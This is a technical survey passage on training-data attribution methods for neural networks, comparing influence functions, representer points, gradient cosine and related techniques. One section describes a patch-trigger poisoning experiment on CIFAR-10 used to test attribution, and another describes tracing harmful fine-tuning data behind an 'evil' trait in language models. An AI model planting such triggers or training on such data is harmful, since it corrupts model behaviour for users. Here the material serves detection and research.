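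Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, also criticise Pearson correlation as a measure of how faithful a surrogate is. They prefer Kendall's rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class. This correlation would be around 0 in the invented case above. They also check whether the models misclassify the same inputs as the same classes.

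Test accuracy is also a poor measure of fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right 85% of the time could disagree on 30% of inputs if they made their mistakes on different images. Yolcu and colleagues found that the support vector machine was about as accurate as the original network over a wide range of C, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell substantially at extreme values. This shows that the surrogate classifies well, but not that its predictions match the original network's on each image.

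A surrogate can use more than the last layer. Engel and colleagues fitted linear models to several measures of similarity between images, including the latent dot product and measures based on gradients over all the parameters. One of the gradient measures, the trace neural tangent kernel, matched the original networks most consistently. It compares the gradients of each class's raw score and sums the results, so it needs a separate gradient for every class. Even with each gradient randomly projected to 10,240 numbers, as in their experiments, storing ten gradients per CIFAR-10 image would take about 20 gigabytes in total.

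### Predicting with the surrogate itself

Another way to close the gap between the surrogate and the network is to use the surrogate's predictions instead of the network's. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) does this with three simple classifiers that take latent representations as input. The first takes a vote among the nearest training examples. The second is a decision tree that takes a vote among the training examples in the leaf the input reaches. The third clusters the training examples and gives each input the majority label of the nearest cluster.

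The training examples that voted are, by construction, a faithful explanation of the wrapper's prediction, but not of the network's. Su and colleagues do not try to make the wrapper match the network, and the two can disagree on any particular input.

They measured the effect on accuracy using three language models and two tasks: detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the range across the three models.

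| Wrapper | Change in accuracy, toxic statements (%) | Change in accuracy, sentence pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.00 to +0.96 | −0.77 to +0.11 |
| Decision tree | −0.22 to +0.32 | −0.92 to +0.18 |
| Clusters | −0.96 to −0.21 | −2.82 to −0.12 |

Accuracy understates the loss, because only about a quarter of the statements were toxic. With one of the models, the decision tree reduced accuracy by only 0.22% but recall, the share of toxic statements caught, by 11.87%. Su and colleagues didn't test image classifiers, so it is unclear how much accuracy ResNet-18 would lose.

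Faithful explanations of this kind can still be very coarse. The cluster wrapper reduced the training set to two or three clusters, each containing thousands of examples. Showing a whole cluster would overwhelm the user, so Su and colleagues suggest showing its most central examples that have the predicted label. Every input assigned to the same cluster would then get the same explanation.

Su and colleagues also looked for training examples whose removal would change a prediction. For the toxicity task, they had to remove a median of 211 of the about 6,900 training statements with the nearest-neighbour wrapper and 6,377 with the cluster wrapper. They always found such a set for both wrappers, but they kept the latent representations fixed, and retraining the language model without those statements could have had a different effect.

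### The cache

In the running case, a representer or DualDA cache holds 512 latent numbers and 10 class weights per training image, or 522 numbers in total. The class weights replace the residuals, so the cache takes up the same 104 megabytes as last-layer gradients stored as two factors. A nearest-neighbour search without class weights needs 102 megabytes.

DualDA can use less space because images with zero weight never contribute to a score. If a quarter of the training images were support vectors, their entries would take only 26 megabytes. Yolcu and colleagues reported about 21 megabytes for both DualDA and representer points on CIFAR-10. That is 111 numbers per image, so the last layer of their modified ResNet-18 must have been much narrower than the usual 512.

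### Effects on the earlier layers

All these methods treat the latent representations as fixed, although the network learned them from the same training images. Refitting the last layer therefore can't reveal how a training image affected the representations themselves. For example, an image of a frog may have helped the network learn to recognise wet skin, and so changed the latent vectors of thousands of other images.

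In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang measured how much this leaves out. For each training image, they estimated how much including it in training raised the model's chance of classifying it correctly. For ResNet-50 networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the increase exceeded 25 percentage points for 18,099 images. They then took latent representations from a network trained on the full dataset and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This made training 720 times faster, but the increase exceeded 25 points for only 38 images.

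The last layer had over 200,000 parameters, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the fixed latent representations already reflected every image, including those left out when the last layer was retrained. The last-layer models still revealed 457 pairs in which a training image had a large effect on a test image, but the estimates differed greatly from those for the full networks.

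Refitting only the last layer may avoid the cancellation that Yeh and colleagues found among last-layer scores. They studied only models trained as a whole and note that the finding may not hold when only the last layer is trained, as in representer points and DualDA.

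## Why different predictions receive the same training examples

Gradient dot products and representer points both score a training example by multiplying two factors. One factor depends only on the training example, and the other measures its similarity to the test input. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* calls these factors global and local importance, and *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) fits influence functions into the same form. Explanations become coarse when global importance varies so much between training examples that local importance hardly affects the ranking.

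### Large gradients win dot products

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the test gradient has length 1 and two training examples are candidates for the top rank.

| Training example | Gradient length | Cosine with test gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Close match | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

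The unrelated example ranks higher because its gradient is 50 times as long. In the earlier three-class case, one residual was about a hundred times as long as another. An unrelated example with such a long gradient needs only a slightly positive cosine to outrank a close match, so it can come first for many different test inputs.

Long vectors still have an advantage when the influence score includes the inverse Hessian, because Hanawa and colleagues show that the score is an ordinary dot product once each gradient is multiplied by H^(−1/2). On CIFAR-10, influence functions and gradient dot products selected only from the very few training images with extremely long vectors, and often selected the same ones regardless of the test input's class.

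Barshan and colleagues found the same few CIFAR-10 outliers in many explanations. They saw a similar problem in a network that classifies surnames by language. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, influence functions listed Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Their method, RelatIF, instead listed names ending in "kov".

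### Representer weights don't depend on the test input

In representer points, a training example's weight is the same for every test input. Suppose three training examples, A, B and C, have the latent representations and weights below, and two test inputs have the latent representations (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1).

| Training example | Latent representation | Weight | Score for (1, 0.1) | Score for (1, −0.1) |
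|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |
| B | (1, −0.1) | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| C | (0.9, 0) | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

C has the highest representer score for both test inputs, although A is identical to the first and B to the second. Cosine similarity ranks A highest for the first test input, with 1 for A, 0.995 for C and 0.980 for B. For the second, the values for A and B are swapped, so B ranks highest. A would outrank C by representer score only if the second number in the test input's latent representation were more than 530 times the first.

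*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) demonstrated the effect on a ResNet that distinguishes cars from horses in CIFAR-10. For four different test images of the same class, representer points returned the same three training images in the same order. Two quite different positive film reviews also received the same three training reviews. The ranking correlated strongly with the part of the score that doesn't depend on the test input.

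### How similar the latent representations are

Training does little to preserve variation within a class in the network's last layer, because the loss depends only on the raw class scores. Two frogs can look very different in their pictures and still have similar latent representations. If latent representations varied widely within a class, differences in similarity could outweigh moderate differences in weight.

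The evidence for this bunching is indirect. Hanawa and colleagues measured cosine similarity on the last hidden layer alone and on all hidden layers joined together. On the identical class test, which checks whether the top example belongs to the predicted class, the last layer scored 0.888 and all layers 0.871. In the identical subclass test, the network learns only merged classes, and the top example should share the test input's original class. On this test the last layer scored 0.636 and all layers 0.738. So the last layer loses some distinctions within a merged class that earlier layers retain, though not all of them, since random choice within the merged class would score only about 0.32.

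These networks had been trained to treat different things, such as frogs and trucks, as one class, so the result may not apply to differences between two frogs. Using all layers isn't a safe remedy either. On handwritten digits, the ranking from a trained network had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from a random one, so much of the ranking didn't depend on what the network had learned.

### Dividing by the length

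The simplest repair for large gradients is to rank by their cosine instead. In the first worked case, the close match then wins by 0.9 to 0.05. For gradients of the last layer, the cosine splits in the same way as the dot product:

cosine of gradients = (cosine of residuals) × (cosine of latent representations)

Hanawa and colleagues point out that the residual factor is never negative for two examples with the same label but can be negative for different labels. The cosine between the residuals is in fact at least 0.5 when the labels match and at most 0.5 when they differ. A residual has one negative entry, −a, for the label, and its positive entries add up to a, so its length is at most √2 × a. If two residuals share a label, their negative entries contribute a × a′ to the dot product and no other term is negative, which gives the lower bound. If the labels differ, each negative entry is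 multiplied by a positive entry or zero, which gives the upper bound. An example from another class can therefore rank first only if its latent representation is at least as close to the test input's as that of every example in the predicted class.

RelatIF, the method of Barshan and colleagues, reaches a similar formula from a constraint. It looks for the training example that can change the test loss most, given a limit on how much the whole model may change. Giving an example with gradient g an extra weight ε shifts the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g. If the shift may have a length of at most δ, then ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹g‖. The change in the test loss is proportional to ε times the influence score, so the training examples rank by

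influence score / ‖H⁻¹g‖

A second version instead limits the expected squared change in the loss and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence. If the Hessian were the identity matrix, both versions would divide by the length of the training gradient and give the same ranking as the gradient cosine.

RelatIF takes more preparation than influence functions. The usual shortcut for influence functions applies the inverse Hessian once per test input, but RelatIF's divisor requires applying it for all 50,000 training images, which is impractical with an iterative solver such as LiSSA. Barshan and colleagues used an approximation based on K-FAC for larger models. The divisors take up only 200 kilobytes. Gradient cosine requires only the gradient lengths, which add very little computation if the gradients are already available.

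### How much normalising helps

Hanawa and colleagues tested these scores on 13 combinations of dataset and model. The six datasets covered images, text and tables, and the models ranged from logistic regression to MobileNetV2, an image network with 2.2 million parameters. They trained each model on a random part of the data, explained 500 test inputs and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average success rates.

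| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Relative influence (RelatIF) | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

With classes of equal size, choosing at random would score about 0.16 on the class test, and choosing at random within the right merged class would score about 0.33 on the subclass test. Influence functions were therefore no better at finding the subclass than choosing a random member of the merged class. Normalising raised the subclass score by 0.35 for both influence functions and gradient dot products.

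The near-perfect class score of gradient cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the residual factor is already higher for examples from the predicted class. The subclass score of 0.753 is more informative. With only two merged classes, every residual has the form (−a, a) or (a, −a), so the residual factor is exactly 1 for all examples with the predicted label and can't distinguish between them. The score must therefore come from the rest of the gradient. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the residual factor alone did no better than chance on this test.

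RelatIF did much worse on CIFAR-10 than its average suggests. On the class test, it scored 0.12 with a small convolutional network and 0.13 with logistic regression, while gradient cosine scored 0.99 and 1.00. Dividing by length probably isn't the cause, because a version of RelatIF that used the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian scored 0.93 and 0.99. For logistic regression, the two matrices are identical if the Fisher matrix uses the model's own probabilities, so the gap probably comes from how Hanawa and colleagues estimated or damped them. In Barshan and colleagues' experiments, using either matrix gave similar examples. Unlike gradient cosine, RelatIF depends on a good inverse of the matrix. Hanawa and colleagues couldn't test it on MobileNetV2 because the inverse took too long to compute.

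### Keeping the original last layer

Sui and colleagues repair representer points differently, in a method called RPS-LJE (representer point selection via local Jacobian expansion). It avoids refitting the last layer with a penalty. The user takes one small step that increases the training loss, from the trained weights W to nearby weights W*. At W the average training gradient is close to zero. A straight-line approximation of that gradient around W* gives

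W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σᵢ H⁻¹gᵢ

where the gradients and the Hessian are those at W*. Multiplying by the test input's latent representation h gives a sum over training examples plus a remainder, W* · h, which the method divides equally among all n examples. The equal shares don't affect the ranking.

For example, the earlier one-weight model had training latents of 1 and 2, targets of 1 and 2, and a trained weight of 1, which makes both residuals zero. Stepping back to a weight of 0.9 gives gradients of −0.1 and −0.4 and a Hessian of 2.5. For a test input with latent value 3, the training examples contribute 0.06 and 0.24, and each also receives an equal share, 1.35. These add up to 3, the original model's output. Stepping back to 0.5 instead gives contributions of 0.3 and 1.2, with equal shares of 0.75. The step size changes the amounts but not the order. On CIFAR-10, the three highest-ranked images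 for one test image stayed the same as the step size varied from 0.0005 to 0.01. With the original representer points, by contrast, the top image changed with the strength of the penalty.

For the four test images that had received the same three examples, RPS-LJE chose 11 different training images for the 12 places. Four images are a very small sample, and it isn't clear that the method removes the cause. Sui and colleagues credit the inverse Hessian with reducing the dominance of examples with large errors. In the worked case with A, B and C, the inverse of the matrix of average latent products raises A's similarity to the first test input from 1.1 to 2.7 times C's, which is still too little to make up for A's weight being 60 times smaller.

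RPS-LJE also ranks training images in much the same order as influence functions restricted to the last layer. For one test image in the paper, the two methods ranked the same three images first, in the same order. RPS-LJE may therefore also tend to select images with large residuals. Sarvmaili and colleagues left both RelatIF and RPS-LJE out of their comparison because, they said, neither performs fundamentally better than the original methods. Ga Wu is an author of both that paper and the one that introduced RPS-LJE.

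### Leaving the labels out of the score

The criterion proposed by Tailor and colleagues doesn't use residuals at all. They approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. It measures how closely two inputs are related by the dot product of the gradients of the network's output, rather than of the loss. The score of a single example is the increase in uncertainty about the test input without it:

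½ log(1 + c² / (v(σ² − u)))

where c is the covariance between the predictions for the two inputs after training, v is the variance of the test prediction, u is the variance of the prediction for the training example, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. The training label doesn't appear, so a wrong label can't raise the score.

Tailor and colleagues also use this formula to explain why RelatIF returns fewer outliers. For a model with one output, each loss gradient is a residual times an output gradient. The full cosine between two loss gradients is therefore c/√(uv) up to sign, because the sizes of the residuals cancel.

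However, a training example's uncertainty lowers its cosine but raises its information score. Suppose that σ² is 1, v is 0.5 and c is 0.2 for two training examples, one with a variance of 0.1 and the other with 0.8. The cosine is 0.89 for the first and 0.32 for the second, while the information scores are 0.04 and 0.17. The Bayesian criterion could therefore still favour unusual images, though not because of their labels. It also has no sign, so it can't distinguish examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

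Finding the best set of examples would take too long, so the method picks one at a time. A faster variant measures how much the uncertainty would fall if the model had only the selected examples, and picks the example with the largest c²/(σ² + u). It then updates the covariances and variances, so a near-copy of an example already selected adds little. Preparation takes one extra pass over the training set to store projected gradients, much as TRAK does.

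Tailor and colleagues tested the method on predictions with a known cause. They put a small patch in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a different pattern for each class, and relabelled those images as the next class. The trained ResNet-9 misclassified nearly all test images with a patch. For each of 100 such test images, they measured the share of the 50 training images with the same pattern that the method ranked in its top 50.

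| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 |
| TRAK, one network | 0.009 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.058 |
| Cosine of latent representations | 0.985 |
| Bayesian criterion, faster variant | 0.974 |
| Bayesian criterion | 1.000 |

Large gradients are a likely reason for the failures. The network had learned the patched images well, so their residuals were probably small, and images it fitted badly could easily outrank them. Cosine similarity between latent representations did almost as well as the Bayesian criterion, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method. The result also limits the claim about bunching, because the patched images remained easy to distinguish from others with the same label. But the patch was conspicuous, and subtler differences may be less well preserved.

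### Coarseness that normalising doesn't remove

Dividing gradients by their length can't help if their directions are themselves coarse. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested the directions in language models in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text, and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in similar formats, and about zero between versions of the same benchmark in different kinds of format. The gradients therefore reflected the form of the answer much more than the subject of the question.

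The pattern also appeared in training data that other researchers had selected with LESS, which uses gradient cosine. When the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the whole pool. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format may improve benchmark scores. They averaged over whole datasets, so the few highest-ranked examples for a particular question could still share its subject.

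Image classifiers have no answer format, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. The nearest equivalent is the label, which largely determines the residual factor. RPS-LJE's explanations of film reviews may show something similar. For a positive review that opened with "This movie", it returned three training reviews that all began with "This". Sui and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate that opening with praise, but the match could also be superficial.

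### The cost for finding wrong labels

Long gradients make explanations repetitive, but they also help find mislabelled images. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so it also removes the differences in self-influence used to identify those images.

RelatIF as published keeps this signal because it divides only by a measure of the training example. In its second version, an image's score for itself is its self-influence divided by the square root of its self-influence. This equals the square root of its self-influence, so the order of the images doesn't change. Only the full cosine removes the signal, because it also divides by the corresponding measure of the test input. This extra division doesn't change how the training examples rank for any one test input.

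The same connection exists for representer points. Sui and colleagues flipped 20 to 30% of the training labels in several datasets, then checked the examples in order of their contribution to their own predictions, largest first. For the original representer points, sorting by the weight alone worked equally well. The large weights that had put the same images in every explanation therefore also identified the wrong labels. RPS-LJE did slightly better, finding about 60 more wrong labels among the cars and horses once 40% of the images had been checked.

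A user can sort training examples by gradient length to look for wrong labels and use the cosine to explain predictions. Computing the cosine already requires the gradient lengths, so the user only has to store them. The cosine list may still leave out a mislabelled image that strongly affected the prediction. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone building a model from faulty data may well want to see the results of both influence functions and RelatIF.

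### When the repeated example is the right answer

One objection to these repairs is that they make explanations look better but less accurate. If an outlier really did shape many predictions, a faithful method should list it for all of them. Barshan and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. For each of 100 test images of handwritten digits, they removed the training image that each method ranked first and retrained a logistic regression with the same random seed. The table gives average changes, with standard errors for the test loss.

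| Method | Change in test loss | Shift in parameters | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The images chosen by influence functions affected the test loss at least as much as those chosen by RelatIF, although the difference is well within the error, so they are not false explanations. But they also changed the rest of the model about ten times as much. They are therefore a poor guide to what is particular to this prediction, though a good guide to which image's removal would change its loss most.

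The objection also applies to the worked case with A, B and C. The contributions add up to 0.56 for both test inputs, and C supplies 0.54 of it. Listing A for one input and B for the other would look more specific, but each would account for less than 2% of the raw score. The surrogate gives both inputs the same raw score, so there is no difference in score to explain. A user can still question whether the surrogate's large weight for C reflects the original network, especially if the ranking changes with the penalty.

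The case for outliers is weaker for deep networks, where influence estimates are much less reliable than for logistic regression and a high score may not correspond to a real effect. Tailor and colleagues removed between 200 and 1,200 training images of the test input's class from CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9. Removing the sets chosen by their label-free criterion changed about as many predictions as removing those chosen by TRAK, or more, and changed more than removing those chosen by influence functions with EK-FAC. They had tuned the noise setting for this task, and results for such large sets are weak evidence about a list of five images. Still, a method can find images that matter without favouring large residuals.

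A user who sees the same outlier image in many explanations can test its effect on those predictions by retraining without it. The same retrained networks can be used for every test input whose explanation includes that image, so the test takes less compute per input. Averaging the change in loss over those inputs should also reduce some of the noise from the random seed.

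## Showing fewer examples and the parts of them that matter

An explanation can be specific to its test input and still be coarse, because the few images it shows may account for little of the total attribution and each image is scored as a whole. Some researchers have tried to make short lists of images more informative, and others trace each score back to parts of the images.

### How much a short list leaves out

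Yolcu and colleagues added up the attribution scores for a dataset of animal photographs, starting with the largest. DualDA at C = 0.1 has sparse weights that make most scores zero, and a thousandth of the training images accounted for all of its attribution. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10, that share would be 50 images, ten times as many as in a list of five. TracIn, gradient cosine and influence functions computed with LiSSA spread the attribution across many more images.

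Discarding the small weights doesn't work well. Yolcu and colleagues tried this with representer points, keeping only as many of the largest weights as DualDA had support vectors. The shortened surrogate soon stopped resembling the original network on the animal photographs and handwritten digits, although it diverged less on CIFAR-10. Together, the many small weights had contributed much to the predictions.

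An older approach is to train the network itself so that a few examples are enough to explain its predictions. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, trained a network together with a surrogate like that of representer points. Their loss is the sum of the network's prediction error, the disagreement between the network and the surrogate, and a penalty on the expected number of non-zero weights in the surrogate.

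The experiments used four small datasets, including one of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images represented by features from a trained ResNet-18. When the surrogate was fitted to an already trained network, the network was accurate, but the two often disagreed if the surrogate used few examples. Predicting with the surrogate itself removed the disagreement but reduced accuracy. Training the network and surrogate together gave high agreement and about the same accuracy as the ordinary network.

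Joint training would be hard to scale up. The surrogate compares each input with the latent representations of all the training images, which change whenever the network does. In the running case, a literal implementation would need a forward pass over 50,000 images at each training step. Iwata and Yoshikawa also chose the examples by their weights alone, so every test input shares the same small set. This reduces the number of examples but increases repetition across test inputs.

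### Choosing a set instead of the top scores

Taking the k highest-scoring examples can waste places on the list, because a method scores each example separately. If the training set holds three near-copies of a frog image, they get almost the same score and can fill three of the five places. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, therefore evaluate the list as a whole. They measure how well a weighted average of the selected examples' loss gradients reproduces the gradient of the test input:

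selection relevance = (squared length of the test gradient) / (squared length of the error)

The score is the average squared length of the test gradient divided by the average squared error, with both averages taken over the test inputs. It is given in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. At 0 dB, the list approximates the gradient no better than a vector of zeros does, and at 10 dB the average squared error is a tenth of the gradient's average squared length. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one.

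Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1) and three training examples have the gradients below.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with test gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Near-copy of A | (2, 0.1) | 2.1 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |

A and its near-copy have the two highest individual scores, but no average of their gradients comes closer to (1, 1) than (2, 0.1), so the pair scores only 0.4 dB. A and B together can produce (0.83, 0.88), which scores 16.6 dB, even though B has the lowest individual score of the three.

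Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then explained their predictions on 1,000 test texts with examples from a pool of 86,600 training texts. They ranked the pool by DataInf (an approximation to influence functions), LESS (gradient similarity) and BM25 (a search formula that measures word overlap without using the model). From each ranking they selected 1, 5, 10 or 25 texts. The simple strategies took the most helpful texts, the most harmful, those with scores furthest from zero, or those with scores closest to zero. They also tested random selection and two earlier methods that favor varied examples, DIVINE and AIDE.

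The paper's own strategy chooses from the 100 highest-ranked texts. It builds a list one text at a time, giving priority to texts that resemble many of the 100 but few of those already on the list. A setting λ balances this coverage against the influence score. The table gives results for lists of ten texts.

| Selection | DataInf and LESS (dB) | BM25 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest scores | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
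| Scores and coverage, λ = 0.5 | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Coverage only, λ = 1 | −19.5 and −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random choice | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Scores closest to zero | −0.1 | −1.0 |

For both gradient-based rankings, selecting texts for coverage worked better than taking those with the largest scores, but the lists were still far worse than random ones. For DataInf and LESS, the least influential texts gave the best results, both in lists of ten and over all four sizes combined. Schoenegger and Roth explain this odd result by noting that removing such texts is the least likely to change the prediction.

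The formula suggests that the least influential texts scored higher because their gradients are short. If the weights could all shrink to zero, no list would have to score below 0 dB. At −22.9 dB, the error is about 14 times as long as the test gradient, and since an average can't be longer than its longest member, the list must contain some very long gradients. A list of texts with gradients close to zero would score about 0 dB, as the least influential texts did, so their higher score doesn't make them good explanations.

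A fine-tuning check also casts doubt on the negative scores. Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one step on the selected texts and measured how much more likely its original answer became than after a step on random texts. Selection relevance had a correlation of only 0.09 with this measure over the whole range, but 0.58 among lists above 0 dB. The gains from coverage with DataInf and LESS therefore fall in a range where selection relevance predicts almost nothing about the effect of fine-tuning.

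The improvement from 22 to 30 dB with BM25 is better evidence for balancing score and coverage, although we can't tell from word overlap alone what the model learned from a text. Schoenegger and Roth treat relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The score is at least easy to compute, since checking a list of ten examples for the ResNet-18 in the running case would take eleven gradients and no retraining.

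### Tracing a score back to the pixels

XDA, which Yolcu and colleagues built on DualDA, shows which parts of the two images produced a DualDA score. It first splits the dot product in that score into one term per latent feature.

Suppose the weight is 0.1, the training image has latent representation (3, 1, 0) and the test input has (2, 4, 5). The dot product is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, so the score is 1. XDA splits this score into 0.6 for the first latent feature, 0.4 for the second and 0 for the third. The third feature is the strongest in the test input, but it can't explain the match because it is absent from the training image.

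Layer-wise relevance propagation then carries each share back through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to the first latent feature, they receive 0.4 and 0.2 of its 0.6. Repeating this down to the input gives every pixel a share, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. XDA does this once through the test input's activations and once through the training image's, producing one map for each, so a list of five examples needs ten maps.

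In one case, a network misclassified a slanted handwritten 9 as a 3. A plain list of training images would show several 3s but not what they had in common with the 9. The XDA maps showed that the network matched three horizontal strokes in the 3s to parts of the 9.

The maps can also explain evidence against a prediction. For a photograph that a network correctly labelled "wolf", ordinary relevance propagation marked the eyes and snout as counting against that label. The training images with the most negative scores all showed foxes, and XDA marked their eyes and snouts too. The network apparently associated such faces more with foxes. In another example, a training photograph labelled "collie" also contained a dalmatian. The photograph counted against the label "dalmatian" for a test image, and the map placed the negative share on the dalmatian rather than the collie.

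There is little evidence that such maps are faithful. Yolcu and colleagues tested them on one handwritten 2 and its five highest-scoring training images, three of which had a similar upper arc. Erasing the base of the test digit reduced the scores of those three by about 60% and those of the other two by about 70%. Erasing the arc instead reduced the scores of the three by about 67% and those of the other two by about 51%. Both results fit the maps, but the test used only one digit and altered the input without retraining the network.

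XDA also has the limits of its surrogate. Its map of a training image shows which pixels make the image resemble the test input in the finished network, not which pixels the network learned from. How the maps look depends partly on the rules for dividing the shares. For the photographs, Yolcu and colleagues used a rule in the first ten layers that made the maps more legible, so a user shouldn't read much into their finest detail.

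Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use gradient cosine instead of a surrogate. They differentiate the score with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of where a small change would raise or lower the score most. In their example, the map for a training photograph of a person and a dog highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog.

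Differentiating a score that already contains gradients takes more computation than an ordinary backward pass. To reduce noise, Bacha and George averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the training image, so explaining one prediction with three images took 150 such calculations. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on photographs 224 pixels across. They warn that some pixel maps look much the same even after the network's parameters are randomised. A convincing map is therefore weak evidence, and they report validating theirs by masking parts of training images and retraining. This tests the maps more directly than any of the XDA experiments do, because it changes what the network could have learned.

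### From pixels to concepts

A pixel map shows where a match lies but not what it consists of. The colour and the outline of a frog occupy many of the same pixels. One way to separate them is to split the latent dot product along directions that stand for concepts. If v is such a direction, with length 1, the concept's part of a DualDA score is

weight × (training latent · v) × (test latent · v)

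The parts add up to the full score if the directions are at right angles to each other and span the whole latent space. Yolcu and colleagues tried this on a picture of a turtle, using single latent features as the directions. One feature responded mostly to turtles, another to domed shapes such as shells and helmets, and a third to scaled or dimpled surfaces. But single features often mix several concepts, which makes the maps diffuse.

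Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, learn the concepts instead. Their method, MOSAIC, explains vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 8,192 entries, with at most 128 active for any word or image patch. Training encourages each entry to cover a compact region of the image and to match the phrase that describes it.

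MOSAIC then uses EK-FAC to calculate a training example's influence and divides it among the dictionary entries and their positions. Each entry's share is its activation times the derivative of the influence with respect to that activation. This attributes the prediction to a training example, then to a concept within it, and then to a phrase or an image patch.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the most influential concepts mattered to the model's answers. On a visual question-answering task, removing the 256 most influential entries changed 38.3% of one model's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active entries. Keeping only the 64 most influential entries preserved 75.0% of the answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active. These tests show that the model uses the concepts, but not that it learned to do so from the listed training examples. They leave stronger validation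 against retraining to future work.

When Yao and colleagues removed the image from the input, the rank correlation between the concepts' old and new scores was between 0.54 and 0.80. For the training examples it was between −0.80 and −0.56, so their order largely reversed. An explanation based on concepts might therefore stay much the same while the training examples behind it change completely.

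This method adds considerable computation. The user must train the autoencoder, then compute gradients and curvature as for ordinary influence functions. To save time, Yao and colleagues first select candidate examples by gradient dot product and apply the full calculation only to those. Even so, models with about 2 billion parameters came close to the limit of their single GPU. The explanation also describes the model with the autoencoder inserted, which can be less accurate than the original. Inserting it in a late layer lowered accuracy on the question-answering task only slightly, from 59.1% to 58.7%, but inserting it in an earlier layer lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

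### Attributing a concept instead of a prediction

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, changes the question. Instead of asking which training examples affected the loss on a test input, it asks which ones affected how strongly a concept is active for that input. The concept is again a direction v, and a is the vector of activations at a chosen layer:

score = (gradient of v · a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (training gradient)

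For the picture of a frog on a leaf, v could be a direction for leaves, and the highest-scoring images would be those that affected the network's response to leaves. Kowal and colleagues tested this on language models, with directions for traits such as "evil", but nobody has yet shown that it works for image classifiers.

They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or faulty code. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, but the experiment tested a general trait and large parts of the training data, not a list of five examples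 for one prediction.

Finding the direction takes some preparation, but after that, scoring the training examples took less than 1% longer than with ordinary influence functions, excluding the inverse Hessian in both cases. A much simpler score, the dot product of v with the training example's activations, was about 20 times as fast to compute.

The simple score sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which had little obvious connection to the trait. But it gave the best results on a real dataset of assistant conversations. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of the data with the safest scores matched the benchmark score of a model trained on all the data, and its evil rating was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the other model.

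Kowal and colleagues also use concepts to show users less text. They group training texts that activate the same entry of a sparse autoencoder and add up each group's influence, so the user sees a few themes instead of many texts. For a prompt about revenge, ordinary influence identified themes such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence identified conspiracy theories and criminality. When they removed whole groups and retrained, removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the trait.

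### Whether finer explanations help people

There is much less evidence about users than about models. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report that influential examples are more relevant to the model than merely similar ones but harder to interpret. They consider it unclear whether such examples help people decide when to trust a model, and call for user studies.

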